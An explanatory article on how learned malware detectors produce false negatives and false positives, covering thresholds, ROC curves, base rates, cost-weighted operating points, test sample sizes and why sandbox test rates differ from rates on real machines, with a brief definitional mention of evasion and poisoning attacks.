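# False negatives and false positives in learned malware detectors, and how attacks change them

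## How a learned detector decides, and the four rates that describe its errors

Malware is software meant to do harm, such as trojans that pose as useful programs, spyware, and ransomware that locks files until the victim pays. Antivirus products examine the files that reach a computer or phone and try to stop malware, if possible before it runs. They sometimes pass a malicious file as harmless, which is a false negative, or flag a harmless file as malicious, which is a false positive.

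Older products relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns of bytes that analysts extract from malware they have already studied. Signatures work well on familiar malware but poorly on anything new. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) says this weakness led developers to machine learning. A learned detector is a program that learns from labelled examples, rather than hand-written rules, to score how likely a file or its behaviour is to be malicious. Someone has to choose how high the score must be before the product acts.

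### From a file to a score

A learned detector has three parts, according to He and colleagues: a data set of example files, a feature extractor that turns each file into numbers, and a model that turns those numbers into a result. The extractor can work from three kinds of material.

Most detectors use static features, which can be read from a file without running it. *FDM* (2026), a framework for planning such systems, lists typical ones, including the functions a program imports, its section headers and its readable strings. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a data set of more than 3.2 million files, with each Windows program represented by 2,568 numbers. Some of these numbers are simple, such as the file's size. Others record how often each byte value occurs, details of the digital signature, or the warnings a standard tool gave when it tried to read the file's structure,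 which is often damaged or unusual in malicious files.

A detector can also work without hand-made features. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network directly on the raw bytes of programs, in sequences that can exceed two million steps. Researchers still use their network, MalConv, as a baseline.

The remaining type of input is a record of the program's behaviour. An analysis system runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and logs the system functions the program calls, the files it touches and its network traffic. *Nebula* (2023) is one model that takes such logs as input. The logs capture what no static feature can, such as code that a program unpacks in memory only while running. But they are slow to produce, and some malware checks for a sandbox and does nothing harmful inside one.

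Training a detector requires labels, which are hard to obtain because judging a suspicious program takes an expert. Joyce and colleagues therefore used the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files. They labeled a file clean if none of the products flagged it on a new scan at least 30 days after its first appearance, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the files in between.

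The training program then adjusts the model until malware tends to score high and clean files low. The *EMBER2024* detector uses LightGBM, a software library that builds decision trees. Each tree runs a series of tests on a file's features (is this number above that value?) until the file reaches an end point, or leaf, which adds a small amount to the score or subtracts one. Training ran for 500 rounds, and each round added a tree to correct part of the error left by the earlier trees. A new file goes through all the trees, and its score comes from the sum of these amounts. Neural networks also produce a score, but they are trained by adjusting a very large number of weights in small steps.

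Scores from different models do not share a scale. Some run from 0 to 1, others can be any number, including a negative one, and a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance that the file is malicious. For the error rates this matters little. What counts is how files rank against each other, and where in the ranking the threshold falls. The threshold is the score at or above which the detector flags a file. With *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold:

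flag the file if *s* ≥ *t*; otherwise pass it.

Whoever runs the detector can change *t* at any time without retraining the model.

Commercial products rarely rely on a single such decision. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, as far as outsiders can infer it, as a chain ordered from fastest to slowest. Signature checks take hundredths of a second, a static model then takes fractions of a second, and a behavioural model comes last and often needs several seconds per file. The static model can have two thresholds. The system passes files that score below the lower one, blocks files that score above the upper one, and sends everything in between to the sandbox. Microsoft's documentation for Defender Antivirus lists a longer set of engines. Light models on the device give a verdict within milliseconds, and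 heavier ones in the cloud examine full file contents or the behaviour of files run in a sandbox. The rates defined below can describe any single layer or the whole chain, as long as it is clear which was measured.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Set the verdict against the truth and there are four possible outcomes. Statisticians call the resulting table a confusion matrix.

| | Detector flags the file | Detector passes the file |
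|---|---|---|
| **File is malware** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **File is clean** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" here means only that the detector raised an alarm. Letting TP, FN, FP and TN also stand for the number of files in each cell, the four rates are:

- True-positive rate, the share of malware that the detector flags: TPR = TP / (TP + FN). Papers also call it the detection rate or recall.
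- False-negative rate, the share of malware that the detector misses: FNR = FN / (TP + FN).
- False-positive rate, the share of clean files that the detector flags: FPR = FP / (FP + TN).
- True-negative rate, the share of clean files that the detector passes: TNR = TN / (FP + TN).

TPR and FNR are calculated from the malware alone, and FPR and TNR from the clean files alone. The detector either flags or passes each file, so TPR + FNR = 1 and FPR + TNR = 1. One rate from each pair is therefore enough to work out all four. Two rates from the same pair are not enough. For example, a detection rate (TPR) of 99% already implies a miss rate (FNR) of 1%, and neither measures false alarms. A program that flagged every file would have a detection rate of 100%, but also a false positive rate of 100%.

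*Bytes to Threats* (2026) presents MalwareFormer, a detector that works on raw bytes, and tests it on 17,211 malicious and 13,022 clean files. The detector flagged 16,966 of the malicious files and missed 245, which gives a TPR of 98.58% and an FNR of 1.42%. It passed 12,769 of the clean files and flagged 253, which gives a TNR of 98.06% and an FPR of 1.94%.

Accuracy and precision combine counts from both rows. Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector gets right, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), which is 98.35% for MalwareFormer. Precision is the share of alarms that are for real malware, TP / (TP + FP), here 16,966 out of 17,219, or 98.5%. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus precision. In this test the two are 1.94% and 1.47%, so confusing them does no harm. They are close because the test set holds slightly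 more malware than clean software. Both accuracy and precision change with the mix of files even when the detector stays the same, and where malware is rare, precision can be far lower than in any test of this kind.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

An invented example shows how the threshold produces the rates. The numbers in it are an illustration and not data. Suppose that the scores of clean files follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Malware scores follow another with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The curves sit well apart but their tails overlap, so a few clean files outscore some of the malware. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, then

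FPR = 1 − Φ(*t*) and TPR = 1 − Φ(*t* − 4).

The table gives three possible thresholds, with the errors to expect in a test of 10,000 clean and 10,000 malicious files.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | about 95% | about 100 | about 475 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | about 82% | 10 | about 1,814 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | about 61% | 1 | about 3,900 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that a chosen threshold produces. All three rows describe the same detector, so a claim that it "catches 95% of malware" is incomplete without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

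The number of malicious files missed for each false positive avoided also rises with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 removes about 90 false positives and lets through some 1,340 more malicious files, or roughly 15 for each false positive avoided. Raising it from 3.09 to 3.72 removes only nine false positives and lets through nearly 2,100 more malicious files, or about 230 for each. The ratio rises because very few clean files score above 3.09, while many malicious files score between 3.09 and 3.72.

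At the middle threshold the detector classifies 9,990 clean and 8,186 malicious files correctly. Its accuracy is near 91%, and its precision is near 99.9% because only 10 of its 8,196 alarms are false. Precision alone is misleading here, since the detector misses nearly one malicious file in five. Accuracy can also mislead when choosing a threshold. In this test it peaks at 97.7% with a threshold of 2, halfway between the two means, but the detector then flags about 228 clean files instead of 10. Accuracy treats false alarms and missed infections as equally bad, although they aren't for most users.

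### The ROC curve

Plotting TPR (vertical axis) against FPR (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold, instead of just three, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing, so both rates are zero, to the top right, where the threshold is below every score and the detector flags everything. A detector that scored files at random would trace the diagonal between these points. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner, flagging all malware and no clean files.

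Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, ignoring ties. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is convenient for comparing models, but it describes a detector in use poorly because it averages over the whole curve, including stretches where the false-positive rate would be intolerable. The invented detector has an AUC of about 0.998 but still misses 18% of malware at an FPR of 0.1%.

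The low-false-positive end of the curve is what matters in practice. Joyce and colleagues say that many detection tasks require false-positive rates below 0.1%, and *Nebula* also treats a very low rate as crucial for deployed systems and reports results at 0.1%. The *EMBER2024* detector has an AUC above 0.99 and flags 94.48% of malware at an FPR of 1%. Its test set has 303,000 malicious files and 303,000 benign ones, so at that FPR it raises about 3,000 false alarms and misses about 16,700 malicious files.

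*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports much better figures for a MalConv detector, with a TPR of 99.92% at an FPR of 0.1% on a collection of 184,103 Windows files. But the paper also found that almost any method could separate the malware in its collection from clean software built with known tools. Even a count of how often each byte value occurs reached an AUC of 0.990. The figures therefore don't show that this detector is that much better than the *EMBER2024* one. An operating point depends on both the detector and the files it runs on, which is one reason why rates in use can differ from rates in a test.

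### What the threshold can change and what it cannot

Raising the threshold removes some files from the flagged list and adds none. The false-positive rate falls if any of the removed files are clean, and the false-negative rate rises if any are malware. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. If the files between the old and new thresholds are all clean or all malware, only one rate changes, so a move can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. No move can reduce both. This holds for any detector with a single threshold, whether or not its scores follow bell curves.

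*Don't Trust Us* (2026), a paper on detecting Android malware, shows the exchange with real files. It begins with Drebin, an established detector that gives each app a weighted sum of its static features, and a threshold of 0.5. Precision was 0.931 but recall only 0.657, so the detector missed about one malicious app in three. A tuned version with its threshold at −0.215 had a precision of 0.846 and a recall of 0.842. Converted into counts, for every 1,000 malicious apps in the test the misses fell from 343 to 158 and the false alarms rose from about 49 to about 153. Overall accuracy improved, from 83.03% to 86.53%. Whether the change was worth making depends on what a missed app costs compared with a wrongly flagged one, and accuracy cannot settle that. (The paper credits the threshold with a significant share of the difference between the two versions, so other tuning may have played some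 part.)

Reducing both errors at once requires changing the scores themselves. Suppose a new feature raised the invented detector's mean malware score from 4 to 5 and left the clean files' scores unchanged. At a threshold of 3.5, the FPR would be about 0.02% and the FNR about 7%, compared with 0.1% and 18% for the old model at 3.09. The two score distributions would overlap less, and the whole ROC curve would move towards the top left corner. Better features, a better model or more representative training data can each have this effect.

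Comparisons between real models are usually less clear. *Bytes to Threats* tested MalwareFormer and an older network, AvastNet, on the same files. At the thresholds used, MalwareFormer made fewer errors of both kinds (245 misses against 291, and 253 false alarms against 320). But AvastNet had a slightly higher AUC, 99.68% against 99.61%, so it must have done better at some other point on the curve. These figures don't show which model would be better at an FPR of 0.1%.

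### Three kinds of attack

So far, this section has assumed that nobody altered the files to change their scores. Malware authors have an obvious reason to do so, and research on attacks against machine learning has standard names for many of the methods they might use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, includes evasion and poisoning among the main classes of attack. Deliberate false alarms have received less attention. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that research on altered files had concentrated on malware, and it studies harmless files altered so that a detector flags them.

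- An evasion attack alters malware, after the detector's training is over, so that the detector passes it as clean.
- A false-positive attack is any deliberate act that gets clean files flagged as malware.
- A poisoning attack corrupts the data on which developers train a detector.

Evasion lowers the scores of particular malicious files below the threshold, which raises the false-negative rate. A false-positive attack that alters clean files raises their scores above the threshold. Poisoning acts earlier, on the model that produces the scores, so it can shift either of the two bell curves or both.

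## What an alarm means when malware is rare, and where to set the threshold

Malware made up around half of the files in most of the tests described so far, but nearly every file on a computer in everyday use is clean. This changes what an alarm means and where the threshold should be set.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector examines *N* files and a share *b* of them, the base rate, is malware. It flags *N* × *b* × TPR malicious files and *N* × (1 − *b*) × FPR clean ones. In the formula for precision, *N* cancels out:

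precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to an alarm. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a data set of phishing websites, gives the same formula and notes that precision always falls with the base rate if the other two rates stay fixed. The effect is easier to see as odds:

real alarms / false alarms = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (TPR / FPR).

The first factor depends only on how common malware is, and the second only on the detector and its threshold.

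Take the invented detector with two bell curves, and suppose it now examines 1,000,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious.

| Threshold | FPR | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 82 | about 1,000 | 7.6% | 99.90% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 61 | about 100 | 38% | 99.986% |
| flags nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | none | 99.990% |

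At the middle threshold, an alarm multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by about 800. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so only about one alarm in 13 is correct. In the balanced test, the same detector had a precision of 99.9% at the same threshold.

The last row shows that accuracy is a misleading measure here. A program that flags nothing classifies 999,900 of 1,000,000 files correctly, which makes it more accurate than the working detector at all three thresholds. *A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019), a study that ranks computer processes by how suspicious they look, calls this the accuracy paradox. Attacks made up between 0.004% and 8.8% of its data. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, attributes the problem to the accuracy formula, which gives a correctly ignored harmless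 item the same weight as a detected attack.

Real data show the same pattern. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports a 37-day run of a learned detector on new releases in PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install Python software. The results cover 91,824 packages, of which 216, or about 1 in 425, were malicious.

| FPR ceiling | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
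|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.75% | 70.14% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.10% | 90.03% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.73% | 99.11% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.18% | 99.78% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.75% | 99.81% |

A detector that flagged nothing would have been 99.76% accurate. The setting that caught 180 of the 216 malicious packages was less accurate than that, and the most accurate setting missed 139 of them.

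Inconsistent terminology makes such figures easy to misread. Erbacher found papers that define the "false alarm rate" as the false-positive rate, as the share of alarms that are false, or as the false-negative rate. He also found "detection rate" used for both precision and the true-positive rate. One review compared figures from papers with different definitions as if they were the same quantity. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, report that incident response teams often deal with "false positive rates" above 50%. That almost certainly means that over half of their alarms are false, because a detector that flagged over half of all clean files would be useless.

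### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The best-known account of the problem, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), is about detecting break-ins rather than malicious files. An intrusion detection system watches activity on a computer or network and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Axelsson argued that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do.

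The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson illustrated it with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers log 1,000,000 audit records a day, each describing an action. The site has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in 10 records, so the base rate of records with traces of an intrusion is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

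With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. Lowering the true-positive rate to 0.7 reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. At the higher false-positive rate, that means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He expected that people would stop caring about the alarms.

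The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it seems. On these assumptions, more than 99.99% of the events that raise no alarm are harmless, but the same would be true with a system that never raised an alarm.

In the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared his requirement with the few published tests. Several systems had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the required rate, including the best performer in a large US military evaluation, but he doubted that the evaluation's simulated background traffic was an adequate test for false alarms. More than two decades later, Erbacher judged that most machine-learning systems for this task still flagged around 1 harmless item in 100, and that rare exceptions flagged only 1 in 1,000.

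### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

Axelsson's figure of 1 in 100,000 is meaningless without its unit, and he admitted having "somewhat skirted" the question of what to count. Suppose his site has 50 computers and the system gives one verdict per computer per day, raising an alarm if any event on that computer looks bad. If the two intrusions hit two different computers, the base rate rises to 4%. But each computer produces 2,000 events a day, so if errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per event becomes about 2% per computer. That still gives roughly one false alarm a day against two real ones. The system's false-positive rate is about 2,000 times higher when measured per computer, but the people who answer its alarms would notice no difference. A larger unit helps only if the detector uses the extra evidence, for example by recognizing a sequence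 of actions that look harmless one at a time.

Erbacher's update shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. He took a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, about 120 million packets an hour, and a system that wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, or about 443,000 an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation rules out having people check every alarm from such a system when it works packet by packet, but it does not rule out learned detectors in general. Erbacher accepts that sessions, which group the packets of one connection, are less problematic.

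Malware detectors are better placed, because a file is a natural unit and a product need not judge the same file again each time someone opens it. Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, found that a security company's customers ran an average of about five programs per computer per day that the company had not seen before. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that is about five false alarms a day for every 1,000 computers, which a small team could check. But the unit varies even among malware detectors. *AsmRAG* (2026), a detector that compares pieces of a program with known code, sets a 1% ceiling on the false-positive rate for individual functions inside programs. A second threshold decides the verdict on the whole file, so the 1% is not comparable with a per-file rate.

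Axelsson's base rate was also a guess, and he called his probabilities subjective. If intrusions were ten times as common, about 17% of alarms would be real instead of 2%, assuming perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. His conclusion would still hold, but base rates for files vary much more than that. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which clean files on a network outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. At that ratio, the invented detector with its threshold at 3.09 would have a precision of 91%. Its precision would fall to 66% at PyPI's base rate and to 7.6% at 1 in 10,000, the rate in the example above.

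Since nobody knows the base rate precisely, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deepfakes, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. At a base rate of 1%, its precision is 47.6%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach about the same precision (47.4%). The paper also suggests checking only the most important decisions, which can raise the base rate among the cases checked. The chain of detectors in an antivirus product can have a similar effect. If the fast early layers clear most clean files, malware makes up a larger share of the files that reach the sandbox.

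The argument also assumes that people treat each alarm separately. Independent alarms about the same suspect multiply the odds of an intrusion. In Axelsson's setting, with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the chance of an intrusion is 1.4% after one alarm and would be 91% after two independent alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* builds on this idea by calculating how long to wait after a signal before acting, since acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring all of them makes the system pointless. The optimal policy was hard to put into practice, but in simulations a simpler version behaved similarly and beat other common policies, such as acting after a fixed number of signals.

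This only partly answers Axelsson's argument. Waiting gives a real intruder more time, and requiring two alarms in the example cuts the share of intrusions caught from 70% to 49%. Requiring a second alarm may not help at all with a file, because a static detector will give the same file the same score every time. The second alarm has to come from different evidence, such as the file's behaviour in a sandbox.

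Erbacher points out that nobody has validated some researchers' claim that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. If it is true, it would also weaken the argument.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Whether to raise the threshold depends on how many false alarms this avoids per extra missed file, and on how much harm each error does. Low precision alone doesn't justify it. In the daily example, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 avoids about 8,900 false alarms and misses 13 more malicious files, or roughly 660 fewer false alarms per extra miss. Raising it further to 3.72 avoids only 43 per extra miss. If a missed file does as much harm as 100 false alarms, only the first increase is worthwhile.

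A general rule follows from comparing the expected costs for one file. Let *L*(*s*) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score *s* is among malware than among clean files. Flagging the file costs something if it is clean, and passing it costs something if it is malware. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

P(malware given *s*) × cost of a false negative > P(clean given *s*) × cost of a false positive.

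By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of those two probabilities is *L*(*s*) × *b* / (1 − *b*). So the rule is to flag the file if

*L*(*s*) > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative).

For the invented detector, *L*(*s*) = e^(4*s* − 8). Because *L*(*s*) rises with the score, the rule gives a single threshold, *t* = 2 + ln(*K*)/4, where *K* is the right-hand side of the inequality.

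| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | FPR | TPR | False alarms a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 0.0008% | 38% | about 8 | 62 |
| 100 | 3.15 | 0.08% | 80% | about 810 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 92% | about 5,000 | 8 |

The threshold in the first row is the best one if the two errors are equally bad, so it also has the highest accuracy, but it misses nearly two thirds of the malware. In the second row only 9% of alarms are real, but this is the best available setting if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. With that weighting, it is worth flagging any file with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious.

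A badly placed threshold can make a detector worse than having no detector. If a miss again counts as much as 100 false alarms, flagging nothing is as bad as 10,000 false alarms a day. Running the detector at an FPR of 1% is slightly worse, because it raises about 10,000 false alarms and still misses five malicious files.

Applying the rule requires the base rate, the two costs and a way to turn scores into probabilities. Saxe and Berlin converted scores by estimating how they were distributed among malware and among clean files in test data, then combining the two distributions with an assumed base rate for the customer's network. The user saw the resulting probability instead of the raw score.

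The costs of misses and false alarms are harder to estimate. Erbacher gives $3.92 million as the average cost of a successful attack, but a missed file doesn't always lead to one, and a false alarm on an obscure tool costs far less than one on a program that a whole company uses. A single ratio between the two costs is therefore at best a rough average.

### Fixing a ceiling on false positives

Most developers avoid these estimates by choosing the highest false-positive rate they will accept and then catching as much malware as they can within it, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best detector under that limit also flags files whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff, so the two approaches differ only in how they set the cutoff.

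Setting a ceiling on the false positive rate still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the daily example, a ceiling of 0.1% is right if a miss is as bad as about 128 false alarms. A ceiling of 0.01% is right only if a miss is as bad as about 10, which few security teams would say they believe. The implied ratio also changes with the base rate. If malware became ten times as common, the cost rule would lower the threshold by about 0.58, while the ceiling would not change it.

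A ceiling on the false-positive rate is mainly useful because it limits how many false alarms people must examine. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that organizations typically set the rate at a level that lets their experts examine every alarm. Its example is 5%, which would be unworkable for a product that scans a million files a day. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) found no agreement on an acceptable rate, though most work that stressed the issue achieved between 0.1% and 1%. Nguyen and colleagues put the limit for products in use at 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less.

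Montaruli and colleagues show why no single threshold suits everyone. PyPI began scanning for malware in 2020 and stopped two years later because there were too many false positives. In interviews that the paper cites, its maintainers said they had about 20 minutes a week for such work. With a 0.1% ceiling on the false positive rate, the detector raised 2.18 false alarms a day, which would take about 15 minutes a week to review at a minute each. Compared with the 1% ceiling, this spared reviewers 700 false alarms over the 37 days but missed 88 more malicious packages, or one for every eight minutes saved. Catching a malicious package is worth eight minutes of review on any plausible view, but the 1% ceiling would have required about two and a half hours a week, more than the maintainers had.

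A large software company that took part in the same study could accept a 10% ceiling because it had only 1,596 package releases to check. Over the same 37 days, it would have had 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. None of its packages was malicious, so the trial could not measure how much malware this setting would have caught.

### Why the area under the curve misleads here

If the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.1%, only the leftmost thousandth of the ROC curve is usable. A detector that caught no malware at false-positive rates below 1%, and all of it at higher rates, would still have an AUC of 0.99.

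Differences in the third decimal place of the AUC can therefore matter a lot. Saxe and Berlin's detector had an AUC of 0.9996 when they split their files at random, and it caught 95.2% of malware at an FPR of 0.1%. When they trained it on older files and tested it on newer ones, the AUC fell only to 0.9979, but the detection rate fell to 67.7%. Nguyen and colleagues compare detectors more widely, using a collection of 20 million files to compare a group of neural networks with a group of decision-tree models.

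| Target FPR | TPR, neural networks (AUC 99.83%) | TPR, decision trees (AUC 98.41%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 52.6% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 9.9% |

AUC can even rank models wrongly. On a smaller collection, a simple statistical model had a higher AUC than a version of MalConv (98.15% against 97.47%), but the area under the simple model's curve below an FPR of 0.1% rounded to zero.

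AUC also stays the same when the base rate changes, but precision changes with it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing this contrast. One alternative to AUC is the area under a plot of precision against recall. Joyce and colleagues measured this for malware that antivirus products had at first failed to detect, mixed with ordinary clean files. The AUC of their main detector was still 0.954, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.572. The second figure holds only for the mix of files in their test, not for a network where malware is rarer.

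AUC remains a reasonable measure for ranking. The 2020 survey of Windows malware classification describes analysts with a backlog of files who want to check the likeliest malware first. They will go through the whole list, so no single threshold matters.

### How many clean files it takes to check a tiny rate

Verifying a low false-positive rate takes many clean files because false positives are so rare. Suppose a detector flags none of *n* independent clean files. If its true false-positive rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The true rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean files with no false positives, under 0.01% takes 30,000, and under 0.001% takes 300,000.

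The company in the PyPI study had no false alarms at the 0.1% setting and a reported accuracy of 100%, but 1,596 packages are only enough to show that the false alarm rate was below about 0.19%. The 13,022 clean files in the MalwareFormer test in *Bytes to Threats* were too few to confirm a rate of 0.01%, even for a detector that made no mistakes on them.

These are minimum numbers, and a good detector can easily fail such a test. One whose true rate is exactly 0.01% has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 clean files without a false positive. Measuring a rate takes far more files than bounding it. Nguyen and colleagues advise that the size of the test set times the desired false-positive rate should be at least 100, which means a million clean files for a rate of 0.01%. With 100 expected false positives, the measured rate falls within about 20% of the true rate in 95% of tests. The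 303,000 clean files in the *EMBER2024* test set are ample at 0.1% but would yield only about 30 false positives at 0.01%.

By this standard, the bottom row of Nguyen and colleagues' own results is uncertain. The false-positive rate they report for the neural networks in that row corresponds to just 12 of the 2,834,441 clean files in their test set. Another test of the same size could plausibly have produced half as many false positives, or nearly twice as many.

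Their main criticism was of how researchers chose thresholds. Researchers usually drew the ROC curve of the test set, found the point where the false-positive rate was, say, 0.1%, and reported the true-positive rate there. But nobody deploying a detector can know which threshold will give 0.1% on future files. The sound procedure is to set the threshold on separate validation data, then report both the false-positive and true-positive rates on the test set. The true-positive rates from the two methods differed by over 30% in some cases, and the gap generally widened as the false-positive rate fell. Even with the sound procedure, the decision trees in the table had an actual false-positive rate of 0.149% for a target of 0.1%.

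In the same paper, averaging five copies of the same neural network, each trained from a different random starting point, raised the true-positive rate from about 69% to 80% at a target false-positive rate of 0.001%. Also shifting the threshold for files on which the copies disagreed added less than half a percentage point.

Later papers have followed the advice on thresholds unevenly. *AsmRAG* sets both of its thresholds on validation data. Joyce and colleagues appear to have read their 94.48% at an FPR of 1% from the test set's curve, but with so many clean files, the error at that rate is probably small. In the PyPI study, the setting that gave a false-positive rate of 10% on the whole repository gave only 2.9% on the company's packages, so even a well-measured threshold may give a different false-positive rate on different files.

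All these sample sizes are correct only if the files are independent, which is rarely true of clean software. The company's 1,596 releases came from only 584 projects. Successive releases of a project tend to share most of their code, so a detector that wrongly flags one is likely to flag the next as well. Such a collection therefore gives a less precise estimate of the false-positive rate than the same number of independent files would.

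## Why rates measured in a test differ from rates in use

Error rates depend on the detector, its threshold and the files it scans. With its threshold at 3.09, the invented detector catches 82% of malware and flags 0.1% of clean files. If the malware on a real network scores one point lower on average than the malware in the test, the detector catches only 46% of it. If the clean files there score half a point higher, the false-positive rate rises to about 0.5%. Neither shift changes the other rate. Ordinary differences between test files and files in use can cause such shifts, and malware authors can also cause them on purpose by disguising their programs.

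Often the difference lies in the mix. Malware comes in families, which are groups of closely related programs, and a detector may find some families much easier than others. If a share *w*₁ of the malware belongs to group 1, a share *w*₂ to group 2 and so on, then

TPR = *w*₁ × TPR₁ + *w*₂ × TPR₂ + …

where TPR₁ is the detection rate within group 1. The same sum over groups of clean files gives the FPR. The base rate appears in neither sum, so a test set that is half malware can still measure both rates correctly. It will get them wrong if the shares of the groups differ from those in use.

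### From the sandbox to real machines

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much test rates can differ from rates in use for detectors that judge programs by their behaviour. Researchers usually train and test these detectors on sandbox traces, which are logs of a program's actions in a sandbox. A product on a customer's computer can't wait for a sandbox to finish, so it has to judge the trace the program leaves on that computer.

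Between January and July 2018, an antivirus company had recorded about 1 million such traces from 26,000 programs on customers' Windows machines in over 100 countries. Around 900 of the programs were malware. The researchers added traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 clean programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained three kinds of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. Some programs had hundreds of traces, so the researchers drew one at random from each program's first day and averaged the results of 100 draws. The table gives approximate figures for the best of the three networks.

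| Training traces | Test traces | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | 49% |
| Sandbox, with remedies | Real machines | 22% |
| Real machines, with remedies | Real machines | 52% |

The miss rate rose from 5% to 83%, or to 51% for a detector trained on data from real machines. The researchers reset the threshold for each test set to keep the false positive rate at 1%, so the whole loss in performance appears as missed malware. A company that kept its old threshold might see part of the loss as extra false alarms.

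Much of the fall in the detection rate comes from which files reach the detector. A behavioural model comes last in the chain, so earlier stages filter out most of the easier files. To isolate this effect, Kaya and colleagues kept the sandbox traces and changed only the mix of malware, so that each family had the same share as on the real machines. The detection rate fell from 93% to 63%.

Part of the fall in the detection rate comes from "generic" malware, which has no known family. It made up 4.8% of the malware in the sandbox test and 23.8% on the real machines. The detector caught 38% of generic malware and 96% of the rest. By the calculation above, raising the generic share alone would lower the detection rate to about 82%. The remaining fall comes from a mix of known families that is harder to detect.

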